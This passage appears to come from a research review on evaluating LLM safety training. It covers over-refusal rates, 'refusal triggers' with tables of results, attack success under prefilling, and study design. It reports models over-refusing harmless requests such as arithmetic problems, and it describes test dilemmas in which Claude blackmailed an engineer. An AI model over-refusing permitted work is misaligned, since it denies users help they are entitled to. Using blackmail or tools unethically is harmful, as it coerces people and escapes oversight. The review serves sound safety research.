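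Evidence on whether safety training harms reasoning is mixed. Accuracy fell sharply in Coalson and Hong's recovery-trained Gemma-2-2B but rose slightly with RECAP. Training with on-policy self-distillation also led to higher scores than using the model's own refusals as SFT data, so the loss depends partly on the training method. Papers would need to report refusals separately and give accuracy on answered questions to show whether a model reasons worse or just answers less often.

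### Refusal triggers

The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests in a test set that a model refuses. It depends on how closely those requests resemble harmful ones, as the re-tests of rerouting on borderline requests showed. A model with no safety training does almost perfectly on this measure. A model trained on the benchmark's own questions can too, and several teams trained models on XSTest's questions.

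In March 2026, Xue and colleagues proposed an explanation for over-refusal. A harmful request also contains harmless material. In their example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video includes the phrase "Can you help me" and the idea of creating a video. Refusal training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can also learn to refuse in response to the harmless parts, which the researchers call refusal triggers.

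They used GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest, then to rewrite the result in three increasingly loose versions. Before training, the Llama-3 model refused 3.6% of the harmless versions. After training with four fifths of the weight on harmless data, it refused 71.4%, and 45.4% of the loosest rewrites. In a Llama-2 model trained on recovery examples, the harmless requests it refused also produced internal activations closer to those of the triggers than the requests it answered did.

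The remedy is to include the harmless versions, with helpful answers, in the retain loss. The next table compares using 248 such examples with using about 22,000 from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The first four result columns give refusal rates on harmless requests; those from Koala are general user questions. Attack success is measured on HEx-PHI, with prefilling used only for Llama-2.

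| Model and training | Harmless data | Koala | GSM8K | Database queries | OR-Bench, hard set | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, none | – | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 16.8% | 84.6% |
| Llama-3, SFT | Alpaca | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3, SFT | Triggers | 21.1% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 59.2% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3, reinforcement learning | Alpaca | 6.7% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 98.5% | 0.3% |
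| Llama-3, reinforcement learning | Triggers | 4.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 57.1% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2, none added | – | 7.8% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| Llama-2, recovery examples | Alpaca | 33.3% | 51.2% | 10.2% | 99.9% | 3.3% |
| Llama-2, recovery examples | Triggers | 12.2% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 55.3% | 5.8% |

The improvement is large for so little data, though attacks succeeded slightly more often. Xue and colleagues write that SFT with their data reduces refusals below the level before training, but their results show refusals at or above that level on every benchmark. More than half of the hard OR-Bench requests still produced refusals.

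The best evidence that closeness to the harmful data matters is that using looser rewrites in the retain loss raised refusals on Koala from 21.1% to 54.6% with the second level of rewriting and 60.3% with the third. But similarity doesn't easily explain the mathematics result. School word problems have little in common with requests for harmful help, so a model that refuses according to similarity should refuse them less often than the rewritten triggers, yet the SFT model refused nearly all of them. Xue and colleagues point out that database commands use suspicious words such as "inject" and "drop", but that doesn't explain the refusals of arithmetic problems. Perhaps SFT had made refusal the default for many kinds of request, and the closely matched examples taught the model to look for actual harm.

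They also scored both attacks and over-refusal by searching for refusal phrases. A vague answer with no such phrase would count as a successful attack on one test and a helpful reply on the other. Some of the apparent trade-off between safety and helpfulness could therefore come from a change in wording.

### Whether training carries over

A test can mislead if it resembles the training data, even with a good judge and an accurate count of refusals. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using a different kind of misbehaviour. Their tests put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it could use tools to reach its goal unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer.

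They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger version of that dataset brought it to about 1%. However, direct training on such dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, so the original test alone would have overstated the improvement.

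In another dataset, Claude advised users who faced dilemmas. These conversations looked much less like the test, but 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of the close imitations, and the resulting model also did better in the audits. This success depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped a final rewrite that brought each answer into line with Anthropic's written principles for Claude, misbehaviour stayed at 19%.

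Kutasov and colleagues also compare released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on the imitations, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

None of this involved refusals or harmful prefixes, and Anthropic's models may respond differently from the small open models used in most work on recovery. But the same risk applies when a model trained on short harmful openings passes a test that also uses them. To check whether explanations help here too, researchers could train one model to stop after a harmful prefix with a stock refusal and another to stop and explain why, then test both on harmful text inserted partway through an ordinary helpful answer.

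### What to hold fixed

A fair comparison of two objectives starts from the same checkpoint, because earlier training can change what later training teaches. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values, depending on the documents they had trained on beforehand. The comparison should also use the same harmful requests, harmful answers, prefix lengths and retain data wherever they apply to both objectives. Otherwise, an improvement that comes from better data may be attributed to the loss.

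Each objective needs its own search over settings such as the learning rate and the safety weight $\alpha$, with an equal budget, since borrowed settings probably explain some of the poor results for rerouting on Qwen and recovery examples on Gemma. Varying $\alpha$ then gives a curve of attack success against over-refusal for each objective. Comparing these curves at the same over-refusal rate and similar capability can show which objective is better. A single point from each curve is not enough if, for example, one method has 2% attack success with 40% over-refusal and another has 5% with 10%.

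For the attacks, the tester should fix the attacker's budget and let the attack adapt to each model. Unmodified requests need the same number of attempts. The judge should be the same throughout, with people checking a sample of each model's answers separately. If those checks give the error rates $a$ and $b$, the tester can correct a single-attempt rate with

$$q=\frac{\text{measured rate}-b}{a-b}.$$

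In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, this turns both 46% and 60% back into 50%.

Most of these studies also have too little data to detect small differences. On HEx-PHI's 330 requests, a measured rate of 3% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, before counting variation between training runs. To distinguish 3% from 5%, a tester needs more requests, several training runs of each objective, and some tests on harmful contexts that neither training set contains.
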